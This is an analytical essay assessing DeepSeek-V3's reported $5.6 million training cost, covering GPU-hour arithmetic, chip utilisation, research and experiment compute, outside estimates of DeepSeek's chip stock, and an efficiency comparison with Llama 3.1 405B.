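At 3.7 days per trillion tokens, a cluster of 2,048 chips uses about 182,000 GPU hours for each trillion, which DeepSeek rounds to 180,000. Multiplying that by 14.8 trillion tokens gives 2,664,000 hours, exactly the number in the table. DeepSeek therefore probably calculated the total from a typical training speed rather than adding up logged hours. The match confirms the multiplication but is not independent evidence that the run took that long.

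A total calculated from a typical training speed may also leave out time lost to interruptions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a utilisation of 21% for steady pre-training of another model, but an average of 18% when the slow steps after restarts are included. If the same gap applied to V3, its pre-training would have taken about a sixth longer and the total cost would be about $6.5 million. DeepSeek reports that V3's training was unusually stable, with no rollbacks to an earlier state, but hardware failures could still have interrupted it.

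A more useful check is whether 2,048 H800s could have done the work in the stated time. Pre-training took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so each chip had to average about 340 trillion operations per second. Epoch AI assumed that an H800 can perform at most 1,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it estimated utilisation at about 23%.

That maximum is for the slower version of the H800, a card that plugs into an ordinary server. DeepSeek describes servers in which a switch connects eight GPUs over Nvidia's fast NVLink connections, which is how the faster version is set up. Using the faster version's higher maximum lowers the utilisation to 17%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* measures against a 16-bit maximum, so its 21% can be compared with V3's 35% on the same basis, although Beam used a much newer chip that is harder to use fully.

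On any of these measures, DeepSeek's chips ran well below their limit. At 100% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, pre-training would have taken about 460,000 GPU hours and cost $0.9 million. No lab comes close to full utilisation, but the calculation shows that the reported hours do not require implausibly fast training. Epoch AI thought the reported cost was, if anything, surprisingly high for a model of this design.

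Its explanation is the traffic between experts. In each of 58 layers, the software has to send each token's vector of 7,168 numbers, at two bytes per number, to eight experts. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, this adds up to about 10^20 bytes. Sending all of it over the network between servers, at 50 gigabytes per second for each chip, would take more than 11 days. The results also have to be sent back, and the backward pass needs its own transfers. Epoch AI estimated that the total transfer time could easily exceed the 55 days of the entire run.

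DeepSeek's own account fits this estimate, since it describes enough data movement that one would expect low utilisation. DeepSeek says communication would take about as long as computation if the two did not overlap. To cut the traffic, it sends each token to at most four servers, then passes it to the right chips over NVLink, which is about three times as fast as the network between servers. DualPipe runs most of the remaining transfers during computation.

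### What outsiders can verify

Anyone can check the size of the model, because DeepSeek published its weights and configuration file. The file lists 58 layers with 256 routed experts each, and every expert consists of three tables of 2,048 × 7,168 numbers. The routed experts therefore hold about 654 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters, leaving about 17 billion for everything else. Each token uses 8 of the 256 routed experts in each layer, or about 20 billion of their parameters. Adding the other 17 billion gives 37 billion active parameters, the figure DeepSeek states.

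The number of training tokens is much harder to verify. DeepSeek has not published the training data, and the weights contain no record of how much text the model processed. Epoch AI considers the reported 14.8 trillion reasonable for a model of this scale, and Meta used about 15 trillion for its largest Llama model of the same year. That makes the number believable, but a lab could train on twice as much text and report the usual amount.

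Outsiders also have to take DeepSeek's word for the number of chips and the length of the run. They could test the speed without repeating the run, since a few hours of training would show how many tokens the chips process per second. However, DeepSeek divided the model's layers among 16 groups of chips and spread the experts in each group over 64 chips. A faithful test would therefore need 1,024 H800s or similar chips, and few people who could borrow that many would use them for an audit.

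### The case for doubt

There were reasonable grounds to doubt the figure. Epoch AI notes that V3 did significantly better on benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3 70B, which took about twice as much compute. DeepSeek also had a motive to understate its compute, since, as Lambert points out, a Chinese company under export controls would naturally want to show that it can do more with less. He says the temptation would be hard to resist. A lab that held chips in breach of the controls would have another reason to report a small cluster. Outside estimates put DeepSeek's total stock of chips far above the reported 2,048, although a lab can own many chips and use only some of them for a given run.

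Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek had understated the cost. It attributes V3's lead over Llama 3 70B to better algorithms, since the Llama model lacks many of V3's design features, and perhaps to better data. This explanation is plausible, but V3's performance is weak evidence of whether the reported cost is accurate, because either excellent software or unreported GPU hours could produce the same benchmark scores.

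Some people also suspected that V3 was trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model is called distillation, and OpenAI's terms forbid competitors to do it. Lambert thinks distillation is hard to prove, because the open web contains so much ChatGPT text that a lab may collect it unintentionally. If the suspicion is right, the reported GPU hours could still be correct, but some of V3's quality would come from compute that OpenAI paid for.

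The arithmetic alone cannot rule out that DeepSeek needed twice the hours it reported to train on 14.8 trillion tokens. Utilisation would then have been about 17% of the 16-bit maximum, slightly below the 18% average in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, which is poor but not absurd. Ten times the hours would mean a utilisation of 3.5%, which is very hard to believe of engineers who later published some of the best training code available.

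The other possibility is that DeepSeek trained V3 on more text than it reported. Its much larger V4-Pro model of 2026 used 33 trillion tokens. If V3 had used as many, the bill at $2 an hour would have been about $12 million. If the hours were also doubled, it would have been about $24 million. An understatement by a factor of two is therefore conceivable, though nothing in particular points to it, but a factor of ten is not. A twofold understatement would halve any gain in effective compute calculated from V3's GPU hours.

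### How the price moves the total

Each dollar of assumed rent per GPU hour adds $2.79 million to the total, so the same run costs $2.8 million at $1 an hour, $8.4 million at $3 and $11.2 million at $4.

DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour is common and not suspiciously low. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026), an AI-driven biology project, also uses $2 an hour and calls this close to the median on-demand price of its GPU in 2026. Rents vary by chip and year, so this doesn't establish what it cost to rent an H800 in China in 2024. For a lab that owns its GPUs, the $30,000 market price Lambert uses for an H100 comes to about $0.86 an hour over four years of constant use, before electricity, networking and staff.

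Dollars are nevertheless a poor basis for estimating effective compute. If another lab repeated V3's training with the same software and chips, but rented the chips at $4 an hour instead of $2, it would pay twice as much. DeepSeek would then look twice as efficient in a dollar comparison, even though both labs had used the same amount of compute. Subsidised electricity, a long-term contract or a fall in rental prices could distort the comparison in the same way.

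GPU hours are also a better measure than dollars for a restricted lab, which may have the money for more chips but no legal way to buy them. A lab with 10,000 H800s can calculate, without knowing chip prices, that V3's entire reported training would use about 3% of its chip time in a year. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI whom Willison quotes, used GPU hours to compare V3 with Meta's largest Llama model.

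A lab with H20s or Huawei's Ascend chips should instead divide the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the speed its own chips reach in practice. A FLOP count doesn't include speedups, so an estimate of V3's efficiency needs both numbers, and the dollar figure adds only an assumption about rent.

### What DeepSeek disclosed later

DeepSeek did not initially disclose the cost of turning V3 into R1, so Epoch AI estimated it. The main stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model generated many answers to each question. Epoch AI used graphs in the R1 paper to estimate that training took about 8,000 steps and that answers averaged about 4,000 tokens. It took the figures of 1,024 questions per step and 64 answers per question from DeepSeek's earlier work. Together these imply about 2 trillion generated tokens and 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or roughly $1 million at the same utilisation as V3's pre-training. Epoch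 AI warned that the number of answers per step was the biggest source of uncertainty in its estimate.

In September 2025 DeepSeek reported in its *Nature* paper on R1 that the model's training took 147,000 H800 hours, or $294,000 at the same $2 an hour. This covers only the additional training on top of V3, and the two together come to $5.87 million. Epoch AI had estimated more than three times that amount for the additional training. Outside estimates can miss by a wide margin when a lab withholds even one or two inputs. V3's cost can be estimated more reliably because DeepSeek published the inputs, though outsiders cannot verify all of them.

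DeepSeek has published less about the cost of its newer models. The introduction to the V3 report has a table of GPU hours and dollars, but the introductions to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) do not, and the account of V4's pre-training gives neither GPU hours nor cluster size. Both newer reports do give active parameters and training tokens, which is enough to roughly estimate pre-training FLOP.

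| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pre-training FLOP by the rule of thumb | Relative to V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1 |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 0.8 |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 3.0 |
| V4.1-Flash | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10^24 | 1.3 |

The estimate for V4.1-Flash needs a small adjustment because the model uses 8 billion parameters per token when reading a prompt and 16 billion when writing an answer. The larger number should apply to training, because the model has to predict every token in the text. The estimate also leaves out the part of the model that processes images, which DeepSeek first trained separately on about 47 billion pairs of images and captions.

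If V4-Pro had run on H800s at V3's speed, its pre-training would have taken about 7.9 million GPU hours, or $15.7 million at $2 an hour. The real number could be quite different because DeepSeek changed the model's design and training software, and V4's training was less stable than V3's. When the loss suddenly jumped, the system returned to an earlier state and temporarily used a safer way of choosing experts, which made training about 20% slower while it was in use. DeepSeek describes the overall overhead as negligible, but any repeated steps would add GPU hours that an estimate based on tokens doesn't include.

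The rule of thumb also covers a shrinking share of the training work. Post-training took 0.2% of V3's reported GPU hours. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them. For V4.1-Flash, it expanded the reinforcement learning with large numbers of automatically generated tasks. Outsiders can estimate how much arithmetic went into pre-training the newer models, but without GPU hours for any of this work, they cannot calculate utilisation or tell how much DeepSeek's training software has improved since V3.

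## What the cost of a final training run leaves out

In early 2025 commentators set DeepSeek's $5.6 million against estimates of hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, as if one side had to be wrong. Much of the dispute came from mixing up these quantities:

- The cost of one run is the chip time that went into the released model, multiplied by a price per hour.
- The cost of development adds what the lab spent to get to that run, including experiments, abandoned runs, generated data and staff.
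- The cost of capacity is what the lab pays to own and operate its chips, whatever it uses them for.

A lab that trains ten models on the same cluster buys the cluster only once, so the cost of each run can be much lower than the cost of the cluster.

### Development and capacity at DeepSeek

Lambert estimates in Interconnects that the pre-training experiments for V3 probably used two to four times the compute in DeepSeek's report. That would be 5.6 to 11.2 million GPU hours, or $11 million to $22 million at $2 an hour. He had no figures from DeepSeek and based his estimate on labs' common practice of testing ideas on thousands of small models, typically with 1 to 7 billion parameters, before committing to a large one.

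That description fits a wide range of compute. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a thousand runs would take 4% of the FLOP of V3's pre-training if each trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, and 13 times V3's FLOP if each trained one with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Two to four is a sensible guess from someone who trains models for a living, but the true figure could be well outside that range.

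The V3 report lists 139 technical authors, and Lambert puts staff costs at more than $10 million a year. Adding $10 million for a year of staff to the cost of the run and the experiments gives a total of between $27 million and $38 million. Lambert's better-known figure of about $500 million is for a year of operating the whole company. Most of that would be chip costs, and he says the figure is less certain because he lacks knowledge of Chinese business costs.

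The largest estimates come from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry. Its report *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20. It put the cost of DeepSeek's servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. DeepSeek shares the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it, and the two use them for trading, serving models, research and training.

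| Quantity | Estimate for DeepSeek | Source |
|---|---|---|
| V3's final run | $5.6 million | DeepSeek |
| Experiments for V3 | $11 million to $22 million | Lambert's multiple, at $2 per GPU hour |
| Staff for a year | More than $10 million | Lambert |
| The whole company for a year | About $500 million | Lambert |
| Servers | $1.6 billion | SemiAnalysis |
| Operating the servers | $944 million, probably over several years | SemiAnalysis |

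### How firm the SemiAnalysis figures are

SemiAnalysis used its own model of the AI chip market to estimate how many chips of each type DeepSeek could use, then calculated what the servers would cost. The German technology site heise online, in *DeepSeek: V3 development is said to have been much more expensive*, lists 10,000 A100s, 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s. The $1.6 billion estimate covers all 60,000 chips, including the older A100s, at about $27,000 each.

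The A100s are the best documented. Yu Lili reports in *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) that High-Flyer's second supercomputer had about 10,000 of them and cost 1 billion yuan. High-Flyer bought them in 2021, before the controls. For the other chips, Patel and colleagues write "we believe" and cite no invoice or supplier. The H100s supposedly came through the grey market, where paperwork is scarce, and some of the H20s may still have been on order.

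Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, said on television that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. heise online suggests this was a misunderstanding of the figure for all Hopper chips, which includes H20s. An H20 has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, so the mixed fleet would match about 24,500 H100s in raw arithmetic.

Even this may be too high. In July 2026 the Serbian news site Naslovi.net reported that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had put its resources at the equivalent of 20,000 H100s, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two (*DeepSeek: 1 NVIDIA GB300 GPU = 4 Huawei Ascend 950 GPUs*). If so, DeepSeek had the equivalent of fewer than 10,000 before that, less than half of what the SemiAnalysis estimate implies for early 2025. The two figures could both be right if Liang left out chips that belong to High-Flyer. Posts quoting a transcript of his remarks to investors went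 viral that month, but Bloomberg had not verified them, according to Fortune (2026).

The $944 million probably covers several years of operation, or includes much more than power and repairs. Liang told Yu in 2023 that electricity and maintenance cost about 1% of the hardware's price per year, which would be $16 million for servers worth $1.6 billion. That seems low, but even at 1.5 kilowatts per chip and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for 60,000 chips would cost only $79 million a year.

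These estimates are consistent with the $5.6 million. Spread over four years of constant use, the servers cost $0.76 per chip-hour. If the $944 million also covers four years, it adds $0.45 per chip-hour, and V3's 2.788 million GPU hours cost DeepSeek $3.4 million. If it covers only one year, those hours cost $7.1 million. Patel and colleagues call the popular "$6M" training cost "wrong" because it leaves out research and the cost of owning the hardware. They are right that it isn't the full cost of V3, but it fits their own figures quite well as the price of the final run.

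### What belongs in an estimate of effective compute

Counting the final run is enough to compare two training methods. But a restricted lab that wants to know what it can produce in a year with a fixed stock of chips has to count everything that occupies those chips. That includes research compute, which is the compute used for experiments, failed runs and data generation outside the final training run.

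Few developers publish a full account of the compute they use outside the final training run. Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, published one for SmolLM3, a conventional model with 3 billion parameters. According to its *The Smol Training Playbook*, the main run took 276,480 GPU hours and ablations took another 115,200. Debugging took 46,080 more, including a restart forced by a fault that appeared only at full scale. Together, ablations and debugging added 58% to the GPU hours of the main run.

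Failed runs and ablations belong in the estimate because they occupy chips that could be doing other work. V3's training had no rollbacks, but DeepSeek may have abandoned earlier attempts. Ablations probably took a larger share at DeepSeek than at Hugging Face, which had a working recipe from a smaller model and chose a standard design. DeepSeek spent several months developing multi-head latent attention alone, according to Patel and colleagues.

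The compute used for earlier models is harder to assign. V3 inherited much of its design from DeepSeek-V2, which has 21 billion active parameters and was trained on 8.1 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives about 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP for V2's pre-training, or 31% of V3's. But DeepSeek also released V2 as a product, so counting all of that compute toward V3 would overstate what V3 required. A yearly total avoids this problem because it counts each run in the year it used the chips.

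The estimate should include the compute used to generate training data if the lab ran that work on its own chips. V3's reported GPU hours apparently exclude both training the R1 models and generating the R1 outputs that V3 learned from. Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek had not disclosed R1's compute because the number would reveal a larger stock of chips. DeepSeek later reported 147,000 GPU hours for R1, about 5% of V3's total. That figure does not support the suspicion, but it is also self-reported.

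Salaries are part of the cost of development but don't count towards effective compute, because paying an engineer uses no chip time. Published code may reduce development costs considerably. If a download saves ten engineers half a year of work each, the lab gains five engineer-years of labour even if its effective compute stays the same.

Idle time reduces the physical compute that efficiency software can multiply. If 10,000 chips are idle 30% of the time, the lab gets the equivalent of 7,000 chips in constant use. An estimate based on FLOP performed already excludes idle time, so subtracting it again would count it twice.

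### How labs divide their compute

Better evidence on research compute comes from companies that disclosed their spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), which both had to report their compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026.

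| Company and period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Other R&D compute per $1 of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |
| Zhipu, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |

These ratios are much higher than Hugging Face's, partly because they include basic research and models that the companies never released. They are also higher than most of Lambert's range for V3, which covers only pre-training experiments. If DeepSeek divided its compute as MiniMax did, final runs costing $5.6 million would mean about $25 million of R&D compute in total. At OpenAI's ratio, the total would be $58 million.

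The spending totals are more reliable than the shares. For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu converted each released model's training FLOP into dollars. They assumed 15% to 35% utilisation for pre-training, a rent of $1.50 to $3 per GPU hour, and a quarter of a year between spending and release. Where a company had not published enough to calculate the FLOP, they used a range, which for MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02 was $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share for final runs falls to 12.2%, but this is a lower bound because Denain and Wu could not remove the research behind those models from the total.

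Zhipu's spending figure covers mainly rented compute and leaves out experiments on its own machines, so the true share for final runs may be lower than 12.3%.

The OpenAI estimate relies on press reports of documents the company showed investors in September 2024, before the year was over. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years and counted $2 billion for research in 2024. For GPT-4.5, a large model that OpenAI released in early 2025, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. That one run would have cost $130 million at the low end of every assumption and $1.2 billion at the high end. The share of the $5 billion spent on final runs could therefore be much lower or higher than 9.6%, but it was probably still a minority.

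All three shares measure spending. Experiments use chips less fully than final runs do, because the chips sit idle between jobs, after crashes and while engineers look for mistakes. Denain and Wu point out that experiments therefore account for a smaller share of the FLOP than of the spending.

The cost of a final run can fall while development gets more expensive. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, yet Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on R&D compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025.

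Chinese developers have faced the same confusion since V3. Reports in November 2025 put the training cost of Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, at $4.6 million. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, replied that the figure was not official and that the cost was hard to quantify "because a major part is research and experiments" (Lv, 2025, *Moonshot AI's CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*).

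### What a published recipe saves

Much of a lab's research compute goes into finding out what works. When one lab publishes a working method, other labs can skip some of that search, but the compute reported for their final training runs won't show the saving. Suppose two labs each train a model in 2.8 million GPU hours. The first used 10 million GPU hours on experiments beforehand, while the second followed a published paper and needed 4 million. Their final runs look equally efficient, but the second lab used about half as much compute in total.

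Liang described this difference to Yu a year and a half before V3. He said that replicating a model costs very little because a lab can do it in a few tries from public papers and code. Research needs "all kinds of experiments and comparisons", so it requires more compute and better people.

The shares in the table limit the saving. If published recipes removed the need for all other R&D compute, MiniMax could do 4.4 times as many final runs with the same budget, and Zhipu 8.1 times as many. If they removed a quarter of it, MiniMax could do only 1.24 times as many and Zhipu 1.28. These gains would be in addition to any efficiency gain within the final run.

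No lab gets near the upper limit. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, and concludes that learning from others does not eliminate the cost of experiments. That is clearly right, but it doesn't show how much they save, because a lab that no longer has to search for a good attention method may use the freed chips to search for something else, leaving the share it spends on final runs unchanged.

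Denain and Wu tested whether companies behind the frontier spend a larger share on final runs than OpenAI does, as they should if they can copy what works. MiniMax does and Zhipu does not, and they call the evidence inconclusive. Even MiniMax's higher share may have little to do with published methods. That share depends heavily on the guess about Hailuo 02. Anthropic has also accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models to train on. If so, those exchanges could have replaced some research too.

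Moonshot's Kimi K2 illustrates why labs keep running their own experiments even when they can start from a published design. The model uses multi-head latent attention and a mixture of experts, a design Moonshot describes as similar to DeepSeek-V3's. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report*, Moonshot still derived the design from its own experiments on how performance changes with scale. It also trained in 16-bit arithmetic, where DeepSeek had used 8-bit, and chose a different optimiser. DeepSeek's publication gave Moonshot a good starting point, but Moonshot evidently wanted to check which parts suited its own model.

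Hugging Face did the same with smaller decisions. Meta had already reported that preventing a model from attending across unrelated documents in the same training batch made little difference on short texts and helped on long ones. Hugging Face ran its own comparison on short texts and also found almost no effect. It didn't test multi-head latent attention because its training software had no implementation of it, so in that case DeepSeek's paper saved no compute.

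Lambert thinks V3's low cost would apply at face value to other labs only if DeepSeek had released all its training data and code. With only a report and weights, they still have to solve many of the same problems again, often by hiring people who have solved them before. But he considers the report the most valuable part of the release.

Some of the saving doesn't require publication. In late 2020 DeepMind showed that AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins, but it didn't release most of the method until July 2021. Knowing only the broad outline, a small academic team built a similar system in about seven months. By Epoch AI's reading of the published charts, the team's system scored 80% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and used roughly half the training compute. Knowing that an approach works helps a lot, and a lab would learn this by using a competitor's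 model even if the competitor published nothing.

### How much compute past innovations needed

Researchers can also estimate the compute used in the search by starting with methods that labs adopted and adding up the experiments behind them. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) identified 36 innovations used in pre-training Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he used the original paper to estimate the total FLOP of all the models trained for it and, where possible, the speed of the hardware.

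V3 used seventeen of the innovations, five of which DeepSeek had developed. The experiments reported for the other twelve used about 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP in total, or 17% of V3's pre-training compute. At the speed of V3's run, they would have taken about 460,000 GPU hours and cost $0.9 million. By this count, DeepSeek saved a fairly modest amount of compute because others had published their work.

Two thirds of the total comes from a Meta study of multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens ahead instead of one. DeepSeek did not save all of that compute, because it used 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP on its own tests when it adapted the idea for V3, 45% as much as the Meta study used.

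However, the count includes only experiments reported in successful papers. Barnett calls his figures a lower bound on the compute used, because they leave out failed ideas and often the later work of showing that a method holds up at scale. If the unreported work was ten times as large as the reported work, the search behind those twelve innovations used nearly twice as much compute as V3's pre-training. Nobody knows the actual multiple, and it matters more to the value of publication than anything in the papers. A restricted lab that reads about a successful method also avoids spending compute on the ideas that failed, provided it would have tried them.

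A quarter of the 36 innovations needed almost no FLOP. Most of these compute the same result more efficiently, so engineers only had to run them briefly to see that they worked. Some still needed many chips at once. One method for splitting a model across a cluster needed hardware with a combined speed of about 480,000 trillion operations per second, roughly that of 480 H100s. Testing such methods takes little compute, but only labs that already have a large cluster can do it.

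Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed with limited compute. A cap at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a cap at the speed of eight H100s. He infers that US export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because the chips there are probably sufficient for current work. This may change, since the compute used to develop each innovation has grown about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If that trend continues, the median will reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028. A lab with 10,000 H800s could perform that much computation in three and a half days at the speed per chip achieved in V3's training.

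The controls hardly stop a large Chinese lab from developing any particular innovation, but they may limit how many ideas it can test in a year, which Barnett's caps don't measure. A lab with a tenth of the chips can run roughly a tenth of the experiments, and if most ideas fail, it will find fewer that work. Barnett expects researchers short of compute to stop unpromising experiments earlier and look for ideas that need less compute, which would reduce this effect. Counting innovations also treats them as equally important, yet the half that a GPT-2-sized cap would have excluded includes multi-head latent attention, DeepSeek's version of mixture of experts and a method for training with 8-bit numbers.

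Barnett's conclusion also affects how much publication helps restricted labs. If they have enough chips to make most discoveries themselves, published methods save them mainly time and engineering work. But if they are limited by how many experiments they can run, each published method frees chips for a search they could not otherwise have run.

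## How much of DeepSeek-V3's efficiency came from software

Most people judge V3's efficiency by comparing it with Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta published that model's weights, GPU hours and a detailed paper in July 2024. Llama is a dense model, so every token passes through all 405 billion parameters. Training V3 took less than a tenth as many GPU hours, and most of that saving came from V3's design. DeepSeek's code for running the chips mattered mainly because the design would have run slowly without it.

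### The comparison with Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's model card *Llama 3.1 8B*, which covers the whole Llama 3.1 family, reports that training the 405B model took 30.84 million H100 hours. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the training used 15.6 trillion tokens and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the amount of compute the rule of thumb for training predicts. Hours on Meta's H100s and DeepSeek's H800s are directly comparable because the two chips do arithmetic at the same speed.

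| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 pre-training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 37 billion | 10.9 |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion | 1.05 |
| Training FLOP | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 11.5 |
| GPU hours | 30.84 million | 2.664 million | 11.6 |
| FLOP per chip per second | 3.4 × 10^14 | 3.4 × 10^14 | 1.0 |

The two ratios in the middle of the table are almost the same, so each chip did nearly the same useful work per second in both runs. V3 was cheaper because it used far fewer parameters for each token and therefore needed fewer operations.

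The speeds match partly by coincidence. Meta measured about 400 trillion operations per second per chip with 16,384 chips running normally. At that speed, the whole run would have taken 26.4 million GPU-hours. The other 4.4 million probably went to later training stages and to interruptions, including 148 caused by faulty GPUs. DeepSeek seems to have calculated its GPU-hours by assuming a typical speed throughout. At steady speed, then, Llama's chips did about 17% more useful work per second than V3's.

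The rule of thumb leaves out the arithmetic of comparing tokens in attention. Based on the two models' published dimensions, including it adds about 14% to V3's FLOP and 4% to Llama's, which lowers the FLOP ratio from 11.5 to 10.6. Andrej Karpathy's figure of "~11X less compute", which Willison quotes, compares Llama's GPU hours with V3's full 2.788 million. All these ratios are between about 10 and 12.

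### Whether the two models are equally good

A compute-equivalent gain requires equal quality. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* compares the two base models, meaning the models before post-training:

| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the Pile, a collection of mostly English text (lower is better) | 0.542 | 0.548 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 84.4 | 87.1 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 52.8 | 64.4 |
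| MATH, competition mathematics | 49.0 | 61.6 |
| HumanEval, programming | 54.9 | 65.2 |
| C-Eval, Chinese exams | 72.5 | 90.1 |
| RACE-High, reading comprehension | 56.8 | 51.3 |

DeepSeek ran these tests itself, and the scores depend heavily on the test settings. Meta's model card reports a score of 61.6 on MMLU-Pro for Llama's base model, almost nine points more than DeepSeek measured, at least partly because Meta let the model reason step by step. Even so, V3 is clearly stronger in mathematics, programming and Chinese.

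Llama has a slightly lower loss than V3. DeepSeek measured loss in bits per byte of text, so differences in how the models split words into tokens don't distort the comparison. We can roughly convert Llama's lead into compute using DeepSeek's previous model, V2, which scored 0.606 with about a third of V3's compute. Llama's lead over V3 is a tenth of V3's improvement over V2. V3 would have needed 13% more compute to match Llama if that whole improvement had come from extra compute, or 27% more if only half of it had.

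V3's efficiency gain over Llama is roughly 9× to 10× when measured by loss. It is more than 11.5× when measured by the mathematics and programming tests, because V3 did better on them with less compute, but determining how much more would require training a larger Llama.

The comparison with Llama also favors V3, because Meta was not trying to save as much compute as possible. It chose a dense model over a mixture of experts "to maximize training stability". A comparison with Qwen2.5 72B, a dense model from Alibaba, might be more relevant to a Chinese lab. Alibaba trained it on 18 trillion tokens, using about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or 2.4 times V3's total. V3 beat it on nearly every test and had a much lower loss, 0.548 against 0.638. V3's gain over Qwen must therefore be larger than 2.4×, though these numbers don't show how much larger.

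### Where the saving in operations came from

The mixture of experts is an obvious possible source of V3's efficiency, but the 10.9-fold difference in active parameters doesn't measure its contribution, because V3 also has more total parameters than Llama (671 billion against 405 billion) and was trained on different text. If the mixture of experts contributed 7×, the highest published estimate near this scale, V3's other differences from Llama contributed about 1.6×. If it contributed 2×, the figure Gundlach and colleagues used, the other differences contributed almost 6×.

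DeepSeek tested two of its smaller changes separately. One, a method of balancing the load between experts, lowered the loss of a 229-billion-parameter model from 0.656 to 0.652. On the rough conversion from V2 to V3, that would be worth less than 10% of training compute. DeepSeek also found that an ordinary penalty for imbalance worked as well if the software calculated it over a whole batch of texts instead of each text separately. A lab that had never read about the new method could have got the same result by making that small change to the old one.

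The other change, multi-token prediction, barely affected the loss of the large test model (0.658 without it, 0.657 with it). The model's HumanEval score rose from 44.5 to 53.7, but its MMLU score fell from 67.5 to 66.6. The method's estimated gain would be close to nothing or quite large, depending on the test.

Epoch AI thinks multi-head latent attention might also have contributed to V3's quality. In DeepSeek's experiments for V2, it gave better model quality than two other ways of shrinking the KV cache, though Epoch AI is unsure how far to trust the results.

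None of these changes is large enough to explain much of a tenfold gain. That leaves the mixture of experts and the training data as the main candidates, and the published experiments don't separate their effects. Someone would have to train both designs on the same text at a similar scale to do that. Outsiders don't have DeepSeek's text, so they could only run the experiment with different data.

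### How DeepSeek hid the traffic between experts

Epoch AI estimated that one transfer between experts would take 11 days. At that rate, the four transfers (out and back, in the forward and backward passes) would take about 45 days of a 54-day run, even before any delays. If the chips had been idle during all of these transfers, V3's reduction in operations would have saved much less time.

To keep the chips busy during these transfers, DualPipe divides the work on each batch into four steps: attention, sending tokens to experts, the experts' computation, and returning the results. The first and third steps use the chip's arithmetic units, and the second and fourth use the network. DualPipe pairs the forward pass of one batch with the backward pass of another and staggers them so that one computes while the other sends data. It feeds batches into the line of chips from both ends so that every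 chip has both forward and backward passes to work on. This requires two copies of the model's parameters, but DeepSeek says the extra memory is modest because the experts are spread over so many chips.

Sending data also takes up part of the chip. DeepSeek set aside 20 of the H800's 132 small processors to move tokens. A token crosses the network only once per server, no matter how many experts it uses there. DeepSeek calculates that each token, still limited to four servers, could use 13 experts instead of eight with the same amount of communication.

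An older published method, ZB1P, had already removed most of the idle time that DualPipe reduces. If a forward pass through one group takes one unit of time and a backward pass takes two, then with V3's 16 groups, and ignoring traffic, the idle time in each training step is 45 units under the standard schedule, 15 under ZB1P and 14 under DualPipe. DualPipe's main advantage over ZB1P is that it runs the traffic at the same time as computation.

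### The run without the overlap

How much time the overlap saved depends on how long the traffic would have taken. Epoch AI's estimate is deliberately pessimistic, because it ignores the limit of four servers per token and assumes two bytes per number. DeepSeek used one byte on the way out and two on the way back. Counting both the server limit and the smaller format, the four transfers would take about 17 days in total at the network's full speed of 50 gigabytes per second. In tests described in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), DeepSeek's chips reached a little over 40 gigabytes per second, which would raise the total to about 21 days.

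DeepSeek says the traffic would take about as long as the computation. That implies a higher figure than a count of bytes does, perhaps because the count leaves out delays in real traffic.

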